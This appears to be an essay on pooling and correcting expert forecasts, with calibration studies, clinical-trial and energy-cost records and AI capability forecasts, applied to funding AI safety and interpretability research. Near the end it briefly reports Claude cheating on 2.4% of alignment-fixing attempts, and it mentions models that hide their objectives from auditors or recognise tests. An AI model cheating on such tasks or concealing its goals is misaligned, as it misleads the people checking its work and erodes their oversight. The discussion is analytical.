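Suppose three people estimate the chance that auditors will pass, given a test. Expert M says 1%, Expert N says 5% and Expert P says 40%. Pooling, or combining their answers into one, could mean taking the mean, which is 15.3%, or the median, which is 5%. An organiser could also take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so Expert P's 40% becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.667. The pooled odds are the cube root of the three odds multiplied together:

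(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.667)^(1/3) = 0.0708,

which converts back to a probability of 0.0708 ÷ 1.0708, or 6.6%. A funder who needs at least a 10% chance to justify preparing for the tool would go ahead on the mean and wait on either of the other figures.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| Expert P says 80% instead | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |
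| Expert M says 0.01% instead | 15.0% | 5% | 1.5% |

The mean is right if the funder thinks one of the three experts has the correct picture and gives each a one-third chance of being that expert. High answers dominate the mean, so it hardly changes when Expert M's answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold drop.

The geometric mean of odds gives that change the same weight as a similar change in the other direction. It suits experts who share most of their evidence and differ in how they weigh it. If a new result doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, so it makes no difference whether the experts update before or after pooling. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 22.9% if the experts update first and 26.6% if their answers are pooled first. The drawback of the geometric mean is that a single answer of 0% makes the pooled answer 0%, whatever the other experts say.

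The median is unaffected if Expert P misread the question or exaggerated to attract funding. This protection can be very useful with a large panel. But the median would be 5% whether P had said 6% or 99%, so it doesn't reflect how high her estimate was, even if she is the only one of the three who has seen the tool work. Often only a few people will see early signs of a breakthrough, and a median will usually leave out their information.

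P's reason for answering 40% matters more than the choice of pooling rule. Suppose she agreed with Expert N on 5% until she saw an unpublished result, which multiplied her odds by about 12.7. If M and N saw the same result and trusted it as much, M would rise to about 11% and N to 40%. The mean would then be 30% and the geometric mean of odds 28%. If P had instead been too optimistic about her own project and returned to 5%, the mean would be 3.7% and the geometric mean of odds 2.9%. Both cases start with the same answers of 1%, 5% and 40%, so no formula can distinguish them from those numbers alone. The panel should therefore share its evidence before anyone pools the answers, as in the discussion stage of the IDEA protocol. If P cannot reveal her result, the organiser could ask a neutral person to look at it in confidence.

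### Combining whole distributions

When experts give full distributions, an organiser can average either the probabilities or the quantiles, and the choice can determine whether the combined forecast keeps the optimistic tail. For example, expert Q thinks auditors will find between 20% and 60% of planted objectives, and expert R thinks they will find between 70% and 100%, with each expert treating every value in their range as equally likely. The pass mark is 90%, so Q gives no chance of passing and R gives a one in three chance.

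Averaging the probabilities keeps both views. The pooled chance of reaching 90% is halfway between 0% and 33%, or about 17%. Averaging the quantiles means taking the midpoint of the two experts' lowest values, the midpoint of their medians, and so on. The resulting distribution is uniform from 45% to 80%, so it gives no chance of reaching 90%. It also puts 29% of the probability on results between 60% and 70%, which both experts had ruled out.

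Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, and never a larger variance. Here both means are 62.5%. The standard deviation is about 25 percentage points after averaging probabilities and 10 after averaging quantiles, because averaging quantiles removes most of the disagreement between the experts from the combined distribution.

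Averaging quantiles gives a narrower range than averaging probabilities, which can be an advantage. If every expert is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities makes the pooled range too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles did better on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, even when the average of the probabilities was overconfident. But economists forecasting next year's inflation usually differ by only about a percentage point. Q and R disagree about whether the tools will work, so averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of a moderately good tool, which neither expects.

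For research breakthroughs, averaging experts' probabilities of success by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028, is a better default than averaging their median arrival dates. Experts who doubt that a tool will ever work may have no median date, but they can still give a probability.

An organiser who has broken success into steps should combine each expert's estimates for the steps before pooling across experts. Suppose one expert gives 90% to the first of two steps and 10% to the second, while another gives 10% and 90%. Each expert's estimates multiply to a 9% chance of overall success, but averaging the experts at each step first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by simulating the whole chain separately for each expert and then mixing the results.

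### Giving better forecasters more weight

All of these calculations give the experts equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed the best-known alternative, often called the classical model. Experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, by giving their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance:

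calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*)).

*N* is the number of seed questions, *pᵢ* is the share of true answers that should fall in bin *i*, *sᵢ* is the share that did, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, an expert whose results fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the bins gets a calibration score of 1. An expert whose results fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half lie outside a 90% range, gets about 0.0001. A separate information score is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. The organiser then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights.

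Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the pooled forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. This is good evidence that some experts deserve more weight than others and that a short test can help identify them.

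The evidence for performance weighting is weaker when applied to optimistic tails. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and scored better overall because they were much more informative. A funder interested in rare successes may not want to give up calibration for informativeness. Twenty seed questions are also too few to reveal much about anyone's tails. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect one result above her 95% quantiles and would see none about 36% of the time. Someone who systematically underrates great successes could easily get the same score. The seed questions would also need to resemble the question of interest, and AI safety has few settled breakthroughs to draw on.

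Equal weights are therefore a sensible starting point for this subject. An organiser who has good seed questions can also report a performance-weighted figure and, if the two figures differ, check which experts were given more or less weight.

### What to publish

The organiser should choose the pooling rule before seeing any answers, and publish every expert's distribution and reasons beside the pooled figure. Readers can then see whether a 15% chance reflects broad agreement or one person's estimate of 40%, and adjust the pooled figure if that person's evidence proves wrong. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) uses a similar format for political forecasts, showing expert, community and AI probabilities side by side with the AI systems' reasons.

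Publishing so much has drawbacks. Few people build interpretability tools, so colleagues could identify Expert P from her reasons even without her name. If she expects that, she may move her answer closer to everyone else's or refuse to take part. Advocates could quote the 40% and opponents the 1%, whereas a single figure from a rule fixed in advance is harder to exploit. A vivid explanation can also persuade readers more than its evidence justifies.

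An organiser can reduce these problems by replacing experts' names with code letters, letting experts approve the wording of their reasons, and removing identifying details. If an expert still objects, the organiser can publish her distribution without her reasons. Publishing only the pooled figure should be a last resort, because a funder who sees only 6.6% cannot tell that one unpublished result might justify raising it to 28%.

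## How often results fall outside experts' ranges, and how to correct for it

All the pooling methods compared in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* improved the calibration of people's combined ranges to some degree, but pooling cannot correct an error that most of the panel makes. If nearly every expert expects a result too soon, the pooled date will also be too early. An organiser can look for shared errors by comparing experts' earlier forecasts with what happened, and then adjust the new forecasts. AI safety has no long record of forecasts to check, so the evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, medicine, engineering and energy. In that evidence, the direction of the errors varies with the kind of forecast.

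### Ranges that are too narrow

Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" for three errors. People can overestimate how well they have done, overestimate how they compare with others, or be too sure that their beliefs are accurate, which is called overprecision. A researcher who assumes her colleagues know more than she does may still give a range that is far too narrow.

Alpert and Raiffa ran the classic experiment in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982). Participants gave five quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each of ten quantities, such as the share of first-year students who prefer bourbon to scotch. So many true values fell outside the ranges that the researchers pleaded with participants to spread their extreme quantiles further apart. In experiments of this kind, people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only 30–60% of the time.

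Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, looked for the cause, using questions such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. The main cause was that people's ranges were too narrow overall, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been given what people knew. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range of that width contains the truth about half the time. Widths also varied somewhat haphazardly, with some ranges too wide and others too narrow, which explained part of the problem. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers, which is another reason to ask experts for the probability of passing a fixed mark.

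Knowing the subject does not seem to make people's ranges more likely to contain the true value. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at a Californian university to give ranges for questions about both the industry and the university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were narrower, so they missed about as often as novices' did.

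Many professionals also fail tests of calibration. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, scored 516 experts from 49 studies on seed questions about subjects such as volcanoes, air traffic control and invasive fish. Only 133 passed a calibration test at the 5% level. If all 516 had been well calibrated, about 490 would have passed. An expert can also fail this test by guessing consistently too high or too low, so the result does not show how much of the error was overprecision.

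One explanation is that people allow for chance in the world but not enough for their own ignorance. In three experiments in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked people about quantities that vary naturally, such as commuting times and house prices. People's distributions were about as spread out as the real ones. But someone who does not know the real distribution should give a wider one, because its centre may be in the wrong place. Participants knew they did not know the real distributions, but still did not widen their answers enough.

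A researcher forecasting an audit score can easily set too narrow a range by ignoring the uncertainty in her estimate of the average. Suppose scores on similar tests vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Based on that variation alone, her 90% range would be about 16 points either side of her best estimate. If the error in her estimate of the average has a standard deviation of 15 points, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points, and her range should be about 30 points either side.

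### Forecasts for one's own project

Counting how often results fall outside experts' ranges does not show whether experts give very good results too much or too little probability. People forecasting their own work usually err by expecting too much. In 1994, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their theses. Their realistic estimates averaged 33.9 days, close to the 27.4 days they predicted if everything went as well as possible. Their worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, and they took an average of 55.5. Only about 30% finished by their realistic date. Newby-Clark and colleagues later found that people predicting when they would finish a task focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones.

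A student's thesis is very different from frontier research, but doctors running clinical trials make a similar error. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of newly registered trials to ask for the probability of three events in their own trial, then waited for the results.

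| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant result for the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | 104 |
| Full recruitment of the planned number of patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 281 |
| Closure by the date first registered | 72.2% | 13.4% | 536 |

Investigators were far more over-optimistic about running the trial than about the treatment. They had some knowledge of the science, since a trial that succeeded had a higher forecast than one that failed about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For closing dates, the figure was only 55%. A funder should therefore lower such forecasts of scientific success but still use them, while forecasts of a project's timetable may contain almost no information.

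Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, and those who did may have been unusually hopeful. The trials with known results were also larger and further advanced than those of investigators who did not reply. But the gap for closing dates is so large that selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Whole technologies that improved faster than expected

Energy experts have made the opposite error. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested experts' past cost distributions for six energy technologies, and those from simple statistical models that extend past trends, against actual costs in 2019. Actual costs were below the median forecasts for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from CMCC, a research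 centre involved in the work. The models also overestimated costs, but their 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. Meng and colleagues think the overestimates were probably caused by a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and markets.

In 2015, a survey asked experts for a wind power cost so low that they saw only a 10% chance of the true cost being lower. Berkeley Lab, which led the survey, reports in *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) that costs had already fallen below these optimistic estimates by 2019. It suggests that competitive auctions, larger turbines, faster industrialisation, low interest rates and low materials prices may all have contributed. The more accurate respondents had given lower costs and a wider gap between their median and 10% estimates.

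This evidence is weaker than the evidence from trials. Even if each of the six technologies had an independent 50% chance of beating its median forecast, five or more would have done so about 11% of the time. The technologies are also related, so they provide fewer than six separate tests. The more recent *Clean technology cost projections* describes many projections for solar panels and batteries as still too pessimistic, which suggests that the pessimism has lasted. But solar panels and batteries are among the great successes of energy research. A technology that never reached the market has no observed cost to compare with a forecast, so the comparison leaves out experts who were too hopeful about it.

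### One project or a whole field

These records suggest that people overestimate their own projects' chances of success while panels underestimate a whole field's chances, and both can happen at once. Suppose ten teams are building different interpretability tools. Each tool has a 10% chance of passing a test, but every team leader says 30%, three times the true figure. A panellist who judges each tool correctly but knows of only four would estimate a 34% chance that at least one passes. If the tools succeed or fail independently, the true chance is 65%, almost twice the panellist's estimate.

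As with Expert L's three tools, the six missing tools cause almost no error in the panellist's estimate if the main obstacle is a step that all the tools share, such as getting access to frontier models.

Ownership does not fully explain the optimism. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether experiments would replicate, and those more familiar with a study were more overconfident. One possible reason is that they took an "inside view", focusing on the details of the case, when an "outside view" of how similar cases had turned out would have been more accurate. Language models have no career at stake, but their forecasts can be just as one-sided. *Predictive Credit* (2026) tests their forecasts of machine-learning experiments. Of 111 clear predictions, 109 were that a change would improve the score. The predicted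 direction was right 65 times, and always predicting an improvement would have been right 64 times. Wind experts, by contrast, were too pessimistic about their industry even though they had reasons to promote it.

What experts judge therefore seems to matter at least as much as who they are. A single trial must pass by a deadline, and one serious setback can make it fail. Many separate improvements can lower the cost of wind power, and growing investment produces more of them. The comparison is confounded because nobody in these studies asked the same experts about both their own project and their whole field. Testing the pattern in AI safety would mean asking dozens of teams for both kinds of forecast, then comparing each kind with the results.

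Expert L's view of her own translation tool is most like an investigator's forecast for a trial. A forecast of the best score that any auditing tool will reach by 2035 is more like a forecast of energy costs, since many teams can contribute, and money and AI assistance may speed them up. The example question falls in between because any team can pass the test, but all of them need access to frontier models, and an outside organisation has to run the test by the end of 2028.

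Another weakness of the comparison with energy is that auditors may face models that are increasingly good at hiding their objectives, whereas the success of earlier turbines does not make a wind engineer's task harder. Growing investment could then produce much better auditing tools without raising the chance that they pass.

### Widening ranges by past hit rates

If an expert's 90% ranges have contained the truth only 50% of the time, an organiser can estimate how much to widen the next one. On a bell curve, a true 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median and a 50% range extends 0.674, so

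widening factor = 1.645 ÷ 0.674 ≈ 2.4.

If an expert gives a median of 50% and a 90% range of 40% to 60%, the corrected range is about 26% to 74%. This correction uses a record of results, whereas the proportional stretching in the IDEA protocol uses the expert's stated confidence.

An organiser with 20 past questions can correct an expert's ranges without assuming a bell curve. For each question, the organiser divides the distance between the truth and the expert's median by the distance from the median to the end of the range on that side. A ratio above 1 means the truth fell outside the range. For the next question, the organiser multiplies the distance from the median to each end of the range by the 19th smallest of the 20 ratios. The new range has about a 90% chance of containing the truth, provided that the new question is like the old ones. If that ratio is 2.5, a range of 40% to 60%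 with a median of 50% becomes 25% to 75%.

A single correction factor for all experts would probably fit many of them badly, though it would be simpler. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 of professionals' 90% ranges and found significant differences in overconfidence between studies, between experts and between questions. Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts were just luck by repeatedly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The experts' average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

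However, an individual expert's record is usually too short to give a precise widening factor. An expert whose ranges contained the true value in five out of ten cases could have a long-run hit rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, which correspond to widening factors of about 7 and 1.2. A sensible compromise is to start with the panel's average factor and move towards the individual's own as their record grows.

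Widening ranges slightly may achieve very little. The 80% ranges for one set of tasks in *Predictive Credit* contained between 46% and 54% of outcomes. Giving the model more background material made its ranges about 21% wider on average, but there was no sign that they contained more outcomes. On a bell curve, a range that contains 50% of outcomes would have to be about 90% wider to contain 80%.

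### Starting from a reference class

An organiser can also set aside an expert's story about a project and ask how similar projects, called a reference class, turned out. The share that succeeded is the base rate. Benjamin and colleagues calculated base rates from thousands of other registered trials, of which 54.0% recruited fully and 27.3% closed on time. They compared the investigators' forecasts with always forecasting the base rate, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

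| Event | Investigators | Always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full recruitment | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closure on time | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The base rate was much more accurate than the expert forecasts, although at 27.3% it was still about twice the share of the investigators' own trials that closed on time (13.4%). Averaging the expert forecasts with the base rate would not have corrected them enough. For closing dates, the average forecast would still have been about 50%.

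Forecasts about a whole field need a different reference class. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws of progress on the records of 62 technologies. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Alignment research has no obvious equivalent of production, and a count of papers or person-years would be a poor substitute because most may contribute nothing to the result.

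Another approach is to ask experts only about what they can judge well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies have fallen. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. For a safety method, experts could rate how long one attempt takes, how many teams work independently and whether success on one model carries over to the next. Researchers would first have to collect enough finished research projects to link those ratings to success.

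### Correcting each tail separately

Widening a range equally on both sides makes its optimistic end more optimistic, which is the wrong correction for someone whose projects nearly always finish late. The organiser can instead use past ratios of actual to forecast time. In a hypothetical example, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of that ratio are 0.9, 1.5 and 3 for projects like Expert S's. For Expert T, who forecasts progress in whole fields, they are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6. The organiser multiplies each expert's median by the three ratios to get the corrected 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.

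| Years until success | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert S on her own tool | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| The same, twice as wide on both sides | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| The same, corrected by the record | 3.6 | 6 | 12 |
| Expert T on any tool in the field | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| The same, twice as wide on both sides | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| The same, corrected by the record | 5 | 8 | 16 |

Doubling the width of Expert S's range gives her a 10% chance of succeeding immediately, but her record implies that even three years would be surprisingly soon. Expert T's early tail should move closer, from seven years to five. An organiser who knew only that both experts' ranges had been too narrow could not have known that they needed different corrections.

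The records need to include projects that never finished, because ratios from finished projects alone make early success look too likely and total failure look impossible. Benjamin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting trials that were still open after their planned closing date.

Measuring how often results fall in the tails takes many more questions than a typical set of seed questions contains. How experts are questioned can matter too. Energy experts interviewed in person have tended to give more optimistic 10% outcomes than those who answered by post or online, so a correction based on online surveys might be too large for interviews.

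### The risk of correcting in the wrong direction

Expert L gave a 60% chance that someone runs the outside test and a 9% chance that auditors pass it, or 5.4% overall. An organiser who assumes she is as overoptimistic as the clinical investigators could reduce her odds by the same factors. The actual odds of a positive finding were about half those implied by the investigators' average forecast, and the actual odds of closing on time were about a seventeenth. These corrections lower her 9% to 4.9% and her 60% to 8.2%, for an overall chance of 0.4%.

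A second organiser thinks the question resembles questions about energy costs and doubles the odds that auditors pass. That raises the probability of passing from 9% to 16.5% and the total to about 10%. Both organisers can cite evidence that experts make mistakes, but their corrected forecasts differ by a factor of about 25.

The first correction is almost certainly too strong. Expert L would not be running the test, and a deadline at the end of 2028 may leave more slack than an investigator's registered closing date did. Her record could also differ from the average investigator's, particularly for small probabilities. But the trials suggest correcting the two parts of her forecast separately and being more sceptical that an organisation will complete a complicated test on time.

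The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in the statistics blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix for narrow ranges will work consistently, and thinks psychological techniques might help a lot more. The differences Lin and Bier found support his doubt about a universal formula. They count less against correcting an expert's ranges using that expert's own long record on similar questions, although hardly anyone in AI safety has such a record.

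When the direction is uncertain, a partial correction is safer. Suppose an organiser knows how large the correction should be but has only a probability *p* of being right about its direction. Leaving the forecast alone produces an error the size of the correction, while a full correction produces either no error or one twice as large. If errors are penalised by their square, a full correction is better than none only when *p* is above 75%, and the best choice is to make a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the full correction, measured in log-odds.

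For example, an organiser might think there is a 60% chance that Expert L's odds of passing should be halved and a 40% chance that they should be doubled. The formula gives a fifth of the full correction, which lowers her estimate from 9% to about 8%. The organiser should publish both figures and the reason for the change, so that a funder who thinks the question is more like wind power can undo the change.

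## What the record of AI forecasts implies for safety research

Forecasts of AI capabilities are a closer comparison for interpretability than clinical trials or wind turbines, since many of the same companies and researchers do both kinds of work. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, but not in every respect. A funder therefore can't assume that experts also underrate the chance of early success in safety research, especially since some of the reasons capabilities arrived early may not apply to safety.

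### Benchmarks that AI passed early

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Participants had given low probabilities to four of the AI results.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
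|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But the results are related, because one improvement in language models can raise every score. At the other extreme, if an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. So the superforecasters did badly even on the most forgiving assumption, while the experts may partly have been unlucky.

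The same people were too hopeful about climate technology, so a general tendency to underrate technology doesn't explain the errors in the AI forecasts. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the true amount.

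Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found no bias overall. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they were too optimistic, they were often badly wrong, with the result more likely to fall below their 10% quantile than between it and their median. Most of these questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, so the details may be out of date, but the difference between forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of everything else has lasted.

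In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and solving two would have roughly matched the forecast for 2026.

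In spring 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

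### The Millennium problems

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the forecasts below.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median date from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports LEAP's forecast for 2040, and Aigazine gives the panel's forecast for 2030. Metaculus had an early question, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, and a stricter one, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The last forecast comes from Alexander.

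| Who | When | Forecast for AI solving a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Late 2024 | 1% before July 2025 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Median date about 2054 |
| LEAP's median expert | 2025 | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, counting substantial help from AI |
| Metaculus, stricter question | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030, median date December 2035 |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 |

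In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Metaculus's stricter question could still remain open for years, because it requires that the AI system work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result.

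The median date of 2054 was 28 years too late, but it doesn't show how small a chance the researchers gave to success by 2026. The median is also less reliable than the survey's size suggests. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts explains that it shows most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents and that a question's framing can change the answers. It sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

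LEAP's two figures allow a rough estimate of the chance of early success. If the 20% chance of success by the end of 2030 was spread evenly from mid-2025, about 5% fell before the end of 2026. On the same assumption, the median date was around 2038. The solution therefore arrived about twelve years before the median expert's central estimate, well inside the optimistic tail. A quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance of success by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, even an expert at 81% would have put only about 15% on success by the end of 2026.

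Some panellists had a good reason to expect an early result. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Panellists with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. The optimists were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although OpenAI solved it first. An organiser who had collected only probabilities would not have known that some of the high forecasts were based on this statement.

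### How much one surprise should count

The Navier–Stokes solution does not prove that anyone forecast badly, but it is still evidence. Suppose a funder thought beforehand that there was a one in four chance that forecasters were underrating AI, and that the true probability in that case was 20% instead of 5%. After the solution, the funder should raise that one in four to about 57%:

(0.25 × 0.20) ÷ (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.57.

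The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds much less evidence than a second independent surprise would, because it came within three months of the first and much the same progress in AI made both possible. People also choose which forecasts to discuss after seeing the results. For example, the 1% chance that Metaculus gave to success before July 2025 was a good forecast, but it gets little attention.

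Repeated misses over several years are harder to excuse than a single one. Fast progress between 2022 and 2025 could have surprised everyone once, but forecasters in 2026 knew about it and could have adjusted. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some of the experts he consulted don't agree that there is a problem. Todd, who gave a 7% chance of a solved Millennium problem by December 2027, plausibly explains his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the acceleration lasted. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected for this. He also says most forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

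Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Safety research lacks a trend that could serve as a similar starting point for forecasts, because it has few benchmarks that several generations of researchers have tried to pass, and those it does have often change between papers.

### Research that AI speeds up

The case for expecting safety results early rests mainly on AI doing more of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 staff, and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The size of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,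 and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Safety researchers also seem to have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 15–30% this year. Anyone who used similar assumptions to forecast the date of an interpretability breakthrough should revise that forecast, so an organiser can't safely reuse answers from before the autumn.

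In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall AI progress to double in speed. AI capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and in a simple model where they matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

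A tenfold speed-up would help some kinds of safety research more than others. If a share *h* of the labour must still go at human speed, and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, then

overall speed-up of labour = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ 10).

Labour is about 5.3 times as fast if a tenth of the work is done at human speed, but only 1.8 times as fast if half of it is. Hubinger expects the hard parts of alignment to need a lot of human involvement, which implies a speedup closer to 1.8. However, safety work that needs few large experiments could gain more than capabilities research from the same labour, because it would spend less time waiting for computing power.

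There is some direct evidence that AI can do alignment work. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude fixed all ten of a set of alignment failures, but also tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. Fixing known failures is easier to score than finding unknown ones, and the result provides little evidence about a future system that hides its failures.

Even a low rate of cheating can produce most of the apparent breakthroughs when real ones are rare. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 attempts at a hard alignment problem, succeed in 1% of them, and cheat in another 2.4% in a way that looks like success. There would be 34 apparent successes, of which 24 would be fake. If checks caught 90% of the cheating, only about a fifth of the remaining apparent successes would be fake. The effect of automated research on the chance of an early success therefore depends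 heavily on how well people can check the results.

### Checking a proof and checking a model

Mathematics is unusually favourable in this respect because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. A failed attempt only wastes computing time, so developers can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted, but for a famous problem that takes much less work than finding the proof.

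Alignment has no agreed statement to prove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and supports this with four narrower claims. Two of these are that experience with earlier models suggests such misalignment is "unlikely" and that experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests it is "somewhat unlikely". These judgements may be reasonable, but no program can verify them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

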